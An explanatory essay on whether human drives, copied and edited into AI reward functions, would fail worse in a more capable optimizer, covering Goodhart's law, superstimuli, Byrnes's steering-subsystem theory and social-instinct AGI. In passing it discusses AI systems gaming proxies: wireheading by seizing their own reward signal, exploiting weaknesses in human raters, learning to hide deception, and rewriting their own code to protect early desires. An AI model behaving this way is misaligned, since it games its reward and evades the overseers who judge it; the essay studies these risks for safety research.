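# Would human drives fail worse in a more capable optimizer?

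## Evolved drives, proxies and Goodhart's law

Drives such as hunger, the avoidance of pain and the wish for company are innate sources of reward or punishment in the brain. They work before an animal knows what they are for. Some AI safety researchers, including Steven Byrnes, propose to work out how human drives operate and build an edited copy into artificial systems. One objection is that drives are rough guides that served creatures of limited ability in the environments where they evolved, and a more capable learner might find and exploit their errors.

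The human taste for sweetness is a small example of the problem. In wild fruit, sugar goes with ripeness and energy, so foragers who followed the taste ate well, but in a shop the same taste can lead people to sweets. Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli*, a short reference entry, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the candy bar, whose sugar, salt and fat are more concentrated than in any ancestral food. He calls its taste "an impossibly distant outlier on the old ancestral graphs". The candy bar is a superstimulus, meaning that it triggers a drive more strongly than anything in the environment where the drive evolved.

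A planner far better than any shopper, but with the same taste for sweetness, might design sweeteners that no confectioner has thought of, buy up the world's sugar, or find a way to stimulate its own taste nerves. It might also foresee the diabetes and eat an apple instead. Nobody has tested this by putting the brain's reward signals into a highly capable system. The evidence comes from animals and people, who have the drives without the extra capability, and from artificial learners, which have some of the capability but different rewards.

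### Why brains reward food and not offspring

Natural selection favours genes that leave copies of themselves, but an animal could hardly learn anything from a brain that rewarded only reproduction. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk explains that the signal would arrive far too late, because by the time the animal could learn from it, the animal would be dead or failing to mate. The signal would also arrive too rarely, since most animals reproduce a few times at best and have many small things to learn first.

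Brains reward immediate goals, such as getting food and warmth. They also reward play and exploration, which bring no benefit at the time but build skills that matter later. What a brain rewards varies with the animal's way of life, so squirrels may find acorns rewarding and beavers may find sticks rewarding, while people respond strongly to faces and voices.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, has terms for the parts of this arrangement. A reward function is the rule that issues reward signals to a learner; in the brain, the set of drives does this job. It can be tiny. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and whose whole style of play grew out of that rule. A value function is the learner's own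 learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The learner corrects the estimate by its prediction error, the gap between what it expected and what it got:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

new value = old value + α × prediction error

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. Suppose a young monkey gives a red fruit a value of 2, eats it, and receives a reward of 10 and no later reward. The error is 8, so with α at 0.25 the value of the fruit rises to 4. The next day the monkey sees the tree, which still has a value of 0. The tree brings no reward but leads to a fruit worth 4, so with γ at 0.9 the error is 3.6 and the value of the tree rises to 0.9. In this way, value spreads backwards from food to whatever leads to food. According to the Asterisk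 essay, some dopamine neurons respond in a pattern that closely parallels such errors.

The same arithmetic makes a distant reward slow to learn from. In this simple method, each run through a sequence carries value back by one step. If the only reward came at the end of a hundred steps, the learner would need a hundred runs before the first step gained any value. Better algorithms spread credit faster, but the learner still has to reach the reward.

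How much a person values something can also change while the reward it gives stays the same. Someone who has just read about tooth decay may value a sweet less, though it tastes just as sweet.

### The steering and learning subsystems

Byrnes assigns the two functions to different parts of the brain. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, which produce little useful output at birth and learn over a lifetime. His steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly innate, and they produce the rewards that the rest of the brain learns from. It also processes visual input itself through the superior colliculus, which detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

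The innate circuits have no concept of a colleague or of professional respect, yet people feel ashamed when they blunder in front of a colleague they admire. Byrnes explains this with what he calls Thought Assessors, learned circuits that connect learned concepts to innate reactions by predicting what the steering subsystem is about to do. If he is right, the rewards that a human brain issues depend partly on what that brain has already learned, and a copy of the innate circuits alone would not reproduce those rewards.

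Some anatomical evidence fits the division. In a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Chen and Macosko draw on recent atlases of the mouse brain. Neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats a small set of types. Chen and Macosko interpret the deep regions as a reward function that evolution specified case by case. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea.

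The stimulation results are stronger evidence than the variety of cell types, which by itself shows only that a region does many specialised jobs. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing. The review isn't independent support, since Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing.

The split remains a hypothesis, and some neuroscientists dispute it. Even the sympathetic Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Some critics object to calling the brain a reinforcement learner, because the term suggests that reward comes from the environment and that the brain maximises a discounted sum of it. Others see evolution as a kind of pretraining, in which genes set an animal's initial circuits and experience modifies those same circuits, so there is no clean line between teacher and learner. The worry about stronger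 optimizers could hold despite much of this disagreement, because the exact anatomy matters mainly to people who want to copy it. It does require some innate circuits that issue rewards and some other process that learns from them.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, useful only while it tracks the goal. Sweetness is a proxy for nourishment, which is a proxy for reproduction. Evolution has no goals in the ordinary sense, but biologists often reason as if it did. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) do so in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, where they list sweet and salty tastes among the proxies that can fail.

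In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For drives, the relevant kind of Goodhart failure is a loss in the real goal caused by pursuing its proxy. John and colleagues argue that using an imperfect proxy always creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, but that it diverges only where nothing in the system counteracts that pressure.

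In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail to track its goal. Their examples involve wind speeds, school tests and bounties on cobras, but each has a biological counterpart.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. A forager who always picks the sweetest fruit gets fruit that is, on average, less nourishing than its sweetness suggests. Suppose that nourishment and noise each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sweetest of ten fruits then scores about 2.2 on sweetness and 1.1 on nourishment, while the sweetest of a thousand scores about 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from a thousand fruits instead of ten doubles the shortfall but still gives the forager more nourishing fruit.

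That result depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same model and found only a very weak effect when the errors were normally distributed. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. The proxy and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pushing the proxy harder does harm.

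In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The candy bar is an example, because sweetness tracked nourishment across the range of wild fruit, and refined sugar lies outside that range. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. A learner can allow for ordinary noise by discounting high scores, but it has no such simple correction for a region it has never sampled.

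*Causal* Goodhart arises when intervening on a proxy does not advance the goal. Sweetness used to come with energy because sugar produced both, but a calorie-free sweetener stirred into water adds only sweetness.

The *adversarial* kind needs a second agent that has its own goals and exploits the first agent's reliance on the proxy. In one spider species whose males court with gifts, some males deceive the female with a worthless one. In artificial systems, the adversary can be the learner itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model could optimize a learned proxy before the true score fell. They judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, so they did not expect to capture adversarial effects, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

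*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some force for drives, because a forager who gets less nourishment than the taste suggested, but more than before, is still better off.

Optimizing a proxy that leaves out something important does not always do damage. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example. Happiness *x* and beauty *y* matter equally, so true value is *x* + *y*, but the optimizer maximises *x* alone. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y stay at or below 20. The optimizer ends at *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, with a true value of about 4.25. That is a clear loss if it started from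 (3, 3), where true value is 6, but a small gain if it started from (2, 2), where true value is 4. For the same proxy and optimizer, the outcome depends on how good things were to begin with and how far the neglected feature can fall.

### What "stronger optimizer" can mean

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. An optimizer's general strength is how well it finds or creates states that score high. At least four abilities contribute to this strength, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

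One is *wider search*, in which the system compares more candidates before it chooses, as in the step from ten fruits to a thousand. The chosen candidate then tends to come from further into the tail of the distribution, where noise makes up more of the score and unfamiliar regions begin.

*Longer planning* means taking account of consequences further ahead. It could restrain a taste for sweets or help satisfy it. A planner that foresees illness in twenty years, and has a drive to avoid pain, has a reason to leave the sweets alone. But planning further ahead would also let it spend ten years building a sugar refinery.

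*More power over the world* lets a system create states that did not exist before. A wider search of a forest would never turn up a candy bar, because someone had to refine the sugar. Likewise, chemists had to make calorie-free sweeteners in a laboratory.

The last is *access to one's own reward signals*, which makes wireheading possible. Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of on what it is meant to track. This takes very little intelligence once an agent has access, as shown by rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains. A capable planner without access might still work out how to get it.

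A proxy can also fail without any change in the optimizer. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the timing of plant growth has shifted, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. The human diet combines this kind of mismatch with a large increase in people's power over the world. A modern shopper's brain is probably no better at searching or planning than a forager's was, even if books and medicine help the shopper foresee more. Obesity is therefore decent evidence about what happens to an old drive in a world that people have rebuilt around it, but much weaker evidence about what the same drive would do in a better planner.

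## The case that stronger optimizers would magnify the failures

Critics of copied drives argue from cases like obesity. An old drive harmed people once they gained power over their food supply, so the critics predict that the same drive would lead to greater harm in a system with far more power. The best-known source for this reasoning is Yudkowsky, who set out its main parts in two short essays in 2007 and returned to it in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essays are about people, and the book is about AI systems that acquire their wants in training, so the argument against transfer (building the brain's reward functions into an artificial learner) extends what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote.

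### Yudkowsky's essays on evolved drives

Yudkowsky begins *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007) by reporting that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest. He attributes this to competition between game companies, and guesses that making a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. Each company therefore has a reason to go slightly further than the others, even when players begin to suffer. Makers of sweets are in the same position. Buyers can taste sugar and fat but not healthfulness, so the makers have much less to gain from a healthy product.

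Yudkowsky argues that buyers can't always refuse a tempting product, because self-control evolved under the same limits as appetite. People can foresee that giving in to a temptation will do harm, but they also imagine harms that don't exist, and ancestors with too much willpower probably starved themselves to make sacrifices to their gods. On his account, people therefore evolved a moderate power to resist, suited to the temptations that hunter-gatherers met. He offers this as a plausible story and gives no evidence for it. He also describes willpower as a mental energy that runs out with use, which psychologists have since disputed. He makes a more useful point about the dead players, who must have used a good deal of willpower to go without food and sleep. Self-control can therefore serve a harmful goal as well as a good one, and more of it would not necessarily protect a system from its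 drives.

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why a drive does not correct itself. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". Selection can only favour, over many generations, whatever worked before. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make an animal want more of what it has just eaten, and those circuits contain no record of why sweetness was worth wanting. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a different screw, whatever its designer intended. If taste buds aimed at health, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious.

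Understanding a drive's history doesn't change the drive either. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes this point about sex in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). He knows that evolution gave him a sex drive so that he would reproduce, but knowing this doesn't make him want to reproduce instead. He does want children, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, as he might if he cared only about spreading his genes. A machine could likewise be clever enough to work out exactly what its drives were for and still follow them.

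### The argument in four premises

Applied to copied drives, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Drives are proxies. They reward sweetness, sex or company because these once went with survival and reproduction.
2. Drives tracked those goals only over the ancestral range, meaning the foods, partners, dangers and companions that human ancestors actually met.
3. A stronger optimizer reaches states outside that range, and it picks the ones that its drives score highest.
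4. Nothing in the copied drives pulls the optimizer back when the score and the goal come apart.

If all four are true, the same drives would do more damage in a stronger optimizer.

How badly the drives fail depends largely on which unfamiliar states the optimizer picks. Most are harmless because the drives score them low and the optimizer doesn't pursue them, just as people don't overeat gravel. The threat comes from states that the drives score too high. A stronger optimizer is more likely to find these, though formal results on proxies differ on how much harm follows.

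### Ice cream, sucralose and spam

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that knowing how a mind came about gives little idea of what it will want once its circumstances change. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), summarises their examples by saying that an observer of human evolution could hardly have foreseen that people would like ice cream, sucralose or contraceptive sex. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who know from studying human evolution that people's taste buds respond to fat, sugar and salt. The aliens could predict that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream.

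Ice cream and candy bars mislead the taste for sweetness by supplying too much energy, while sucralose, an artificial sweetener, misleads it by supplying almost none. A designer might try to repair the drive by reducing the reward for very energy-rich food, which would help with ice cream but not with sucralose. To prevent both failures, the designer would have to anticipate both.

The example supports a fairly limited claim, because the aliens can't name the product but do get its general kind right. That might be enough for a designer who only wants to know where to be careful. Designers who copied known drives would also know which drives the system started with, but not what a capable learner might invent to satisfy them.

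Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to human judgement in a comment on an AI safety forum. He imagines a system that writes sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100. He grants that the system looks no further ahead than the next rating and can't take control of the rating button. He still expects it to go wrong, because human judgement is reliable only up to a certain intensity of search. People evolved to weigh arguments from other people. A system that searched much harder than any person would find sentences that earned high ratings by exploiting weaknesses in the rater's mind.

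His example is an early web search engine that ranks pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". This works while people write pages for ordinary reasons. Once many people use the engine, spammers write pages that repeat "omelet" beside an advertisement for Viagra. Such pages were always possible, but nobody had a reason to write one until the ranking rewarded it.

One reader replied that nobody needs to search so hard, since many copies of a roughly human-level system could do very useful work. A further reply was that building an aligned system that performs at about human level may be harder than building one that gets top ratings by making the rater's judgement fail. The comment gives a reason to expect human judgement to fail under enough search, but nobody in the exchange measured how much search that would take.

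### Proxy failure in brains, companies and evolution

John and colleagues explain such cases with one theory, which they call proxy failure. A *regulator* is anything with an apparent goal, such as a government, a peahen or a part of the brain. It rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French officials who wanted fewer rats offered a bounty for each rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the city and some people began breeding rats for the money.

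Proxy failure can happen without anyone cheating. In the theory's account of addiction, the regulator is the brain system that prioritises behaviours. The agents are patterns of neural activity that represent different actions and compete for time, attention and energy, and dopamine signals are the proxy for value. A drug that directly raises dopamine strengthens the patterns that led to taking it, however bad the drug is for the person. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds other activities less worthwhile.

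Rewarding a proxy encourages any action that raises it, and in a complex system many such actions do nothing for the goal. Evolution could fit a proxy only to the environments in which a species lived, but countless others might arise later. Random change alone will tend to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. Optimization makes this more likely by steering towards environments where raising the proxy no longer serves the goal, as the rat bounty did when it made rat farming profitable.

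This reasoning supports the premises that drives worked over a limited range and that a stronger optimizer would leave that range. John and colleagues acknowledge that the link they propose between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing. Their article is theoretical and includes no experiment on whether stronger optimizers do worse. Addiction isn't a good test of that question either, because an addict isn't a better planner than other people, and the drug works by giving access to the signal. Dopamine also resembles a learner's prediction error more than it resembles a drive. A machine with copied drives might lack an equivalent of the chemical route that drugs use, though it might have other weak points.

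The theory gives less support to the premise that nothing restrains an optimizer. John and colleagues describe many checks on proxy failure, often imposed from a higher level. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, they may keep the calls short and sell less. But a company that loses enough sales will go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to change the rule. Natural selection similarly removes birds whose ornaments are too cumbersome for them to survive. Most people restrain their own drug use, and law and custom restrain it further.

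Most of these checks lie outside the drives. Copying the drives into a system would not subject it to natural selection, and a powerful system might evade the law. Its makers could add their own checks, but the theory doesn't specify how strong those would need to be.

In the theory, artificial sweeteners are an example of capable creatures using the failure of a lower-level drive to serve a higher-level goal. Sweeteners activate the same receptors as sugar, so the receptors fail to identify nourishment, but a person who wants a sweet drink without the calories can have one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sucralose as something that nobody could have foreseen from human evolution.

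### Competing goals as a remedy

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary published with the article, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) accept that very efficient optimization of a proxy does harm, but propose competition among many goals as a defence. They point out that the hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other goals, and that people learn many more. The striatum, a deep brain region that helps to select actions, can act as a "parliament" where these goals compete. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but they approximate fitness better in balance than when one dominates. On this view, addiction and rumination are states in which the system is stuck on a single goal.

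Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also apply the idea to beliefs, genes and societies. Their example from artificial agents is a population that evolves by playing rock-paper-scissors. If every agent plays rock, a mutant that always plays paper takes over, and the population can cycle through the same strategies without improving. A varied population forces agents to find really new strategies. This example shows a benefit of variety among agents, so it is only an analogy for several drives inside one agent.

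The brain example matters more for transfer, because a designer who copied a whole set of drives would copy some of the competition between them. Fear of illness could then restrain an appetite for sweets. But John and colleagues argue that a system which ranks its options consistently behaves as if it had a single score, however many inputs go into that score. A very capable planner might therefore treat the whole set of drives as one proxy and look for a state that satisfied every drive while serving none of their original purposes.

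Human choices may not be that consistent. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues emphasise that the balance between goals keeps shifting, but they do not test whether that balance would survive in a more capable learner. Drives that switch off when satisfied, as hunger does, might restrain such a learner as much as competing drives would.

### Optimizing against a drive and optimizing with it

Much of the evidence for the argument comes from companies and their customers. A food company can test hundreds of recipes and compare their sales. The company wants money, but the taste for sweetness and the diabetes are the customer's, so the strong optimizer is acting on someone else's drive, not its own. The same is true of game makers and their players, and of the imagined system whose sentences a person rates.

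Such cases support the premises that drives are proxies and are reliable only over a limited range. They also show that a determined search can find stimuli outside that range. They are much weaker evidence that a strong optimizer would use such stimuli on itself, because the company and the customer want different things. A customer who had the company's laboratories might use them to make something both delicious and harmless.

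In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky considers how a drive could be satisfied with less harm. He likes chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would accept a redesign of either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. Anyone who could make either change would be a far stronger optimizer than today's shopper, but would like sweetness just as much and would probably be healthier. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* gives a small real example of planning that served a drive without obvious harm. Alexander mentions a man who used a spreadsheet to score the women he might date, and who is by all accounts very happy with his partner.

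Contraception is better evidence for the critics. People used their intelligence to separate sex from reproduction, and knowing what the sex drive was for did not stop them. So, to satisfy a drive, optimizers do go beyond the conditions in which it evolved. People disagree about whether this is a failure, because contraception prevents the reproduction that evolution selected for but often serves people's own goals.

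A critic of transfer can reply that something like the food company exists inside a single learner. In Byrnes's terms, transfer would join a more powerful learning subsystem to a steering subsystem of ordinary human quality. The learning subsystem might then search for whatever makes the innate circuits respond, much as the company searches for whatever makes customers buy, and this would put the fixed drives under the kind of pressure customers face now. The reply holds only if the learner aims at the rewards themselves, and it might instead aim at things it has learned to value.

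People or other machines could also design superstimuli for a machine with human drives. The evidence about food companies would then apply quite directly, however well the machine managed its own appetites.

### The premises most open to doubt

A stronger optimizer may well avoid the states in which its drives go wrong, because the ability that lets it reach them might also let it foresee the harm. The copied drives may well restrain it too. Human drives compete, some switch off when satisfied, and a copy could include compassion and the wish for approval as well as hunger.

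The premise that drives are proxies needs a clearer statement of what they are proxies for. Contraception is a failure if the goal is reproduction, but it may be one of the successes if the goal is a life that people would choose for themselves.

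## The case for giving AI systems edited human drives

Supporters of transfer care more about how people turn out than about what evolution selected for. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and some are kind even when it requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. Whatever makes them kind already exists, so researchers could in principle find it and build it into a machine. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) start from much the same idea in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One of these is to work out what the brain rewards.

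The case also depends on the claim that people are kind partly because of innate drives. If kindness came entirely from upbringing, designers could ignore the drives produced by the hypothalamus and rely on raising AI systems well.

### Why upbringing might not be enough

People have occasionally raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth as members of the family. Byrnes observes that such stories often end in terrible injuries. The animals had a loving home but lacked the drives that lead a human child to respond to that love.

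Byrnes gives further reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which summarises his 2026 revision of a series of posts. One is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games from reward, would keep making random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and wouldn't start fighting for justice. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise aggression, and to others that organise parenting and sociability. He expects that people have similar groups.

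MuZero shows only that a learner needs some reward. A system rewarded for making money might still learn to treat its customers well, though perhaps only while doing so was profitable. The rodent findings are better evidence because they concern actual social drives, but caring for pups is very different from caring about justice. Upbringing also matters, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and Byrnes's own formula includes suitable experience as well as suitable drives.

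The case looks stronger when compared with the alternatives. A system that learns from reward needs some reward function, so designers who reject human drives must write a different one, and small changes to it can greatly change what the system learns. If the rewards for winning and losing were swapped, AlphaZero would learn to lose very well. Kindness is much harder to specify than winning. A designer might punish a system for deceiving people, but can do so only when somebody detects the deception, so the system may learn not to get caught. Critics therefore need to show both that copied drives would go wrong and that some other reward function would do less harm.

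Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes and co-authored the roadmap, thinks the brain is a good place to look for better training signals. In his view, AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored these signals. Byrnes similarly reckons that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He wants to imitate how the brain teaches itself but sees no need to copy the brain exactly.

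Marblestone also mentions a suggestion by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who takes hope from the maternal instinct because it lets a baby control a far more capable mother. The example is relevant to stronger optimizers because the mother's drives lead her to serve someone weaker than herself. But the instinct evolved for mothers and babies, and no drive evolved for a machine that looks after people.

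### Three ways to find the brain's rewards

Mineault and colleagues use the broad term *loss function*, meaning a score that a learner tries to reduce in training. Such a score can come from a drive or from an error in recognising a picture. They assess three ways of finding out which scores the brain uses.

One way to look for the brain's loss functions is to match artificial networks to brain data. Researchers train networks with different loss functions on a task that brains also perform, such as recognising objects, then compare activity inside each network with brain recordings. If one loss function reliably produced the most brain-like network, it would be a good candidate for the brain's own. Most of this work concerns vision, hearing, language and movement. It might help to make an AI system see more reliably, but it is an indirect way to look for the source of compassion.

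Another approach infers rewards from behaviour and from dopamine signals. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what an agent does to a reward function that would explain it. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, however, and the answer depends on how rational the researcher assumes the agent to be. Dopamine could narrow the choice. If some dopamine neurons report the prediction error, researchers can rearrange the learning equation to recover the reward:

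reward = prediction error + value of the present situation − γ × value of the next situation

When the young monkey from the earlier example ate the fruit, its error was 8 and it had given the fruit a value of 2, so the reward was 10. When it saw the tree, its error was 3.6, the tree had a value of 0, and the fruit to come was worth 4. With γ at 0.9, the reward was 3.6 + 0 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. The monkey has learned to like the tree but has no innate drive towards trees. Its behaviour alone might not show this, because it approaches both the tree and the fruit.

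The calculation works only if the researchers know the values. If they thought the fruit was worth 3 instead of 4, they would calculate a reward of 0.9 for the tree and conclude that the monkey finds trees innately rewarding. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, which depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. They present the method as a possibility that nobody has fully worked out.

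The remaining approach is to catalogue evolutionarily ancient drives by comparing the brains of different mammals. Designers could then build those drives into artificial agents, or simulate agents that have them. This approach is the closest to transfer as Byrnes imagines it.

Whichever method succeeded, Mineault and colleagues would want to screen human reward functions, keep the useful ones and discard those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. An exact copy would reproduce human faults such as waging war and favouring one's own group. Mineault and colleagues also argue that two species competing for the same niche often come into conflict, and that AI systems might get on better with people if the systems wanted somewhat different things.

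This case draws on *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), which suggested that emotions and behaviours common to all mammals could help to describe human values. A follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. In that proposal, an AI system uses the drives as a first guess about what people want and refines it by watching them, so it may need fewer examples. This is a more modest use of neuroscience than giving the system the drives themselves. A system that treated the taste for sweetness as a fact about people would not crave sweetness itself, and it could correct its guess when it saw someone refuse a cake.

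### The paperclip argument

Mineault and colleagues use a well-known thought experiment to show why human rewards might be worth having. Someone asks a superintelligent system to make paperclips, and it turns everything into paperclips, including the people who built it. A system with rewards derived from human ones would probably behave differently. Social drives would make it reluctant to cause suffering. A drive to explore safely would make it avoid large, irreversible changes, even if it had misunderstood the task. And if its drives weakened as it satisfied them, each additional paperclip would reward it less than the last.

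The argument is strong when the alternative is a system that wants only paperclips, but that is a weak alternative. It also assumes that the copied drives would keep working in a superintelligence, which critics deny. A system might satisfy its reluctance to cause suffering by making sure it never saw any. Human drives also haven't stopped people from making large, irreversible changes to the world, such as wiping out other species. The thought experiment does show how several drives could each block the same disaster, so that if one failed, another could still prevent it.

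### Hurdles

The roadmap acknowledges that researchers are far from any of this. The most discouraging evidence on matching networks to brain data comes from Brain-Score, a benchmark that measures how closely a network's internal activity resembles brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine visual datasets had stayed flat for about six years, while networks saturated many other benchmarks.

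They suggest that the networks may be too similar to one another, the scores too noisy, or the tests too weak to tell one loss function from another. One result they cite illustrates the last problem. Researchers compared a network that predicted the next word with one that translated German into English. The two predicted brain activity equally well in English-only speakers listening to podcasts. The listeners weren't translating from German, so a good match doesn't reveal what the brain is trying to do.

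The flat scores count against the matching method, but they concern vision and have little bearing on whether neuroscientists can find drives in the hypothalamus. That search is difficult because human rewards have many components, depend on context and change over a lifetime. Inverse reinforcement learning works only on fairly small problems, under assumptions that probably don't hold for people. Neuroscientists also lack good tools for tracing how genes build the circuits that issue rewards. They know a lot about the reward circuits for food, partly because drug companies want to treat obesity, but much less about affection, parental care and the other social drives, which matter most for transfer.

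Songbirds are an encouraging exception, because neuroscientists have traced at least one reward in them that depends on learned content, as human shame or admiration would. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. According to the Asterisk essay, these error signals fade when the bird is singing to a mate rather than practising. The bird seems to have an innate wish to match a song that it must first learn. Birdsong is much easier to measure than shame, though, because researchers can record a note and compare it with the tutor's.

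Later progress has come mostly from studies of individual circuits in animals. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek more company when reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a separate hypothalamic circuit that controls mating by combining a mouse's internal state with social contact. These studies come much closer to a catalogue of social drives than the visual scores do, but they concern mice, and researchers who find a circuit must still work out the rule it follows.

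Byrnes has published hypotheses about how human social instincts work, but he says they need far more experimental data, especially maps of how neurons connect. Marblestone expects testing them to take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes still says no one knows what code to put in the reward function of a brain-like system to make it care whether people live or die. He has added "reward function design" to the research programmes he recommends and gives it four stars out of five for priority. One of his reasons is that AI researchers don't yet have the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work.

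### Social-instinct AGI

Byrnes calls his version of transfer "social-instinct AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual work people can do. Researchers would first reverse-engineer the steering circuits behind human social and moral feelings. They would then edit those circuits, install them as the system's reward function, and give the system experiences from which it could develop good values.

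Byrnes contrasts this with "controlled AGI", in which designers choose a goal, such as a better solar cell, and try to make the system want that and nothing dangerous. They would trust a controlled AGI because they knew its goal. They might not know a social-instinct AGI's goals in any detail, but they would know the process that had produced them. Byrnes recommends work on both, partly because they could be combined. Social instincts might act as a safeguard in a system built mainly for one task. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because people are at least an example of what those instincts can produce, and nature offers no example of a controlled AGI.

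Byrnes doesn't expect to find separate innate circuits for altruism and justice. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another post in his series, gives examples of the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for, though he doesn't claim they are accurate or complete. In his best-developed example, laughter, he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus responds when an animal detects slight signs of danger but has no other reason to think it is in trouble, as when a friend tickles it. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. As a child grows up and learns about the world, more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about a job interview, come to set off the same reaction.

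Editing would mean weakening some drives and strengthening others. Byrnes would probably leave out or reduce the drives behind spite, rage, teenage rebellion and lust for power. He thinks the circuit behind spite and picking fights is separable from the one behind compassion for friends. If so, designers could remove spite and strengthen compassion, perhaps beyond any human level. But he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. For instance, the drive that makes people defend their friends might also make them hate their friends' enemies.

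The system would still need to grow up. In 2017 the AI researcher David Jilk and colleagues suggested giving a machine human-like social drives and then raising it in a loving human family. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk proposes modelling the whole machine on the human mind, arguing that no formula for reward could capture human interests. Byrnes thinks a family would probably work but might be too slow. A machine that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live through twenty years in about a week, but not if it had to spend thousands of hours talking to people at human speed. He wonders whether it could learn mostly by watching videos of people, which developers can speed up.

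A brain-like system would also keep learning after its designers deployed it, as adults do when they move to a distant city and drop habits their parents taught them. Byrnes thinks that, given enough time, its drives and surroundings would shape its behaviour more than its early training did. Some desires acquired early might last, especially if the system could rewrite its own code to protect them. But designers who rely on good early training to make up for poor drives would be taking a large risk.

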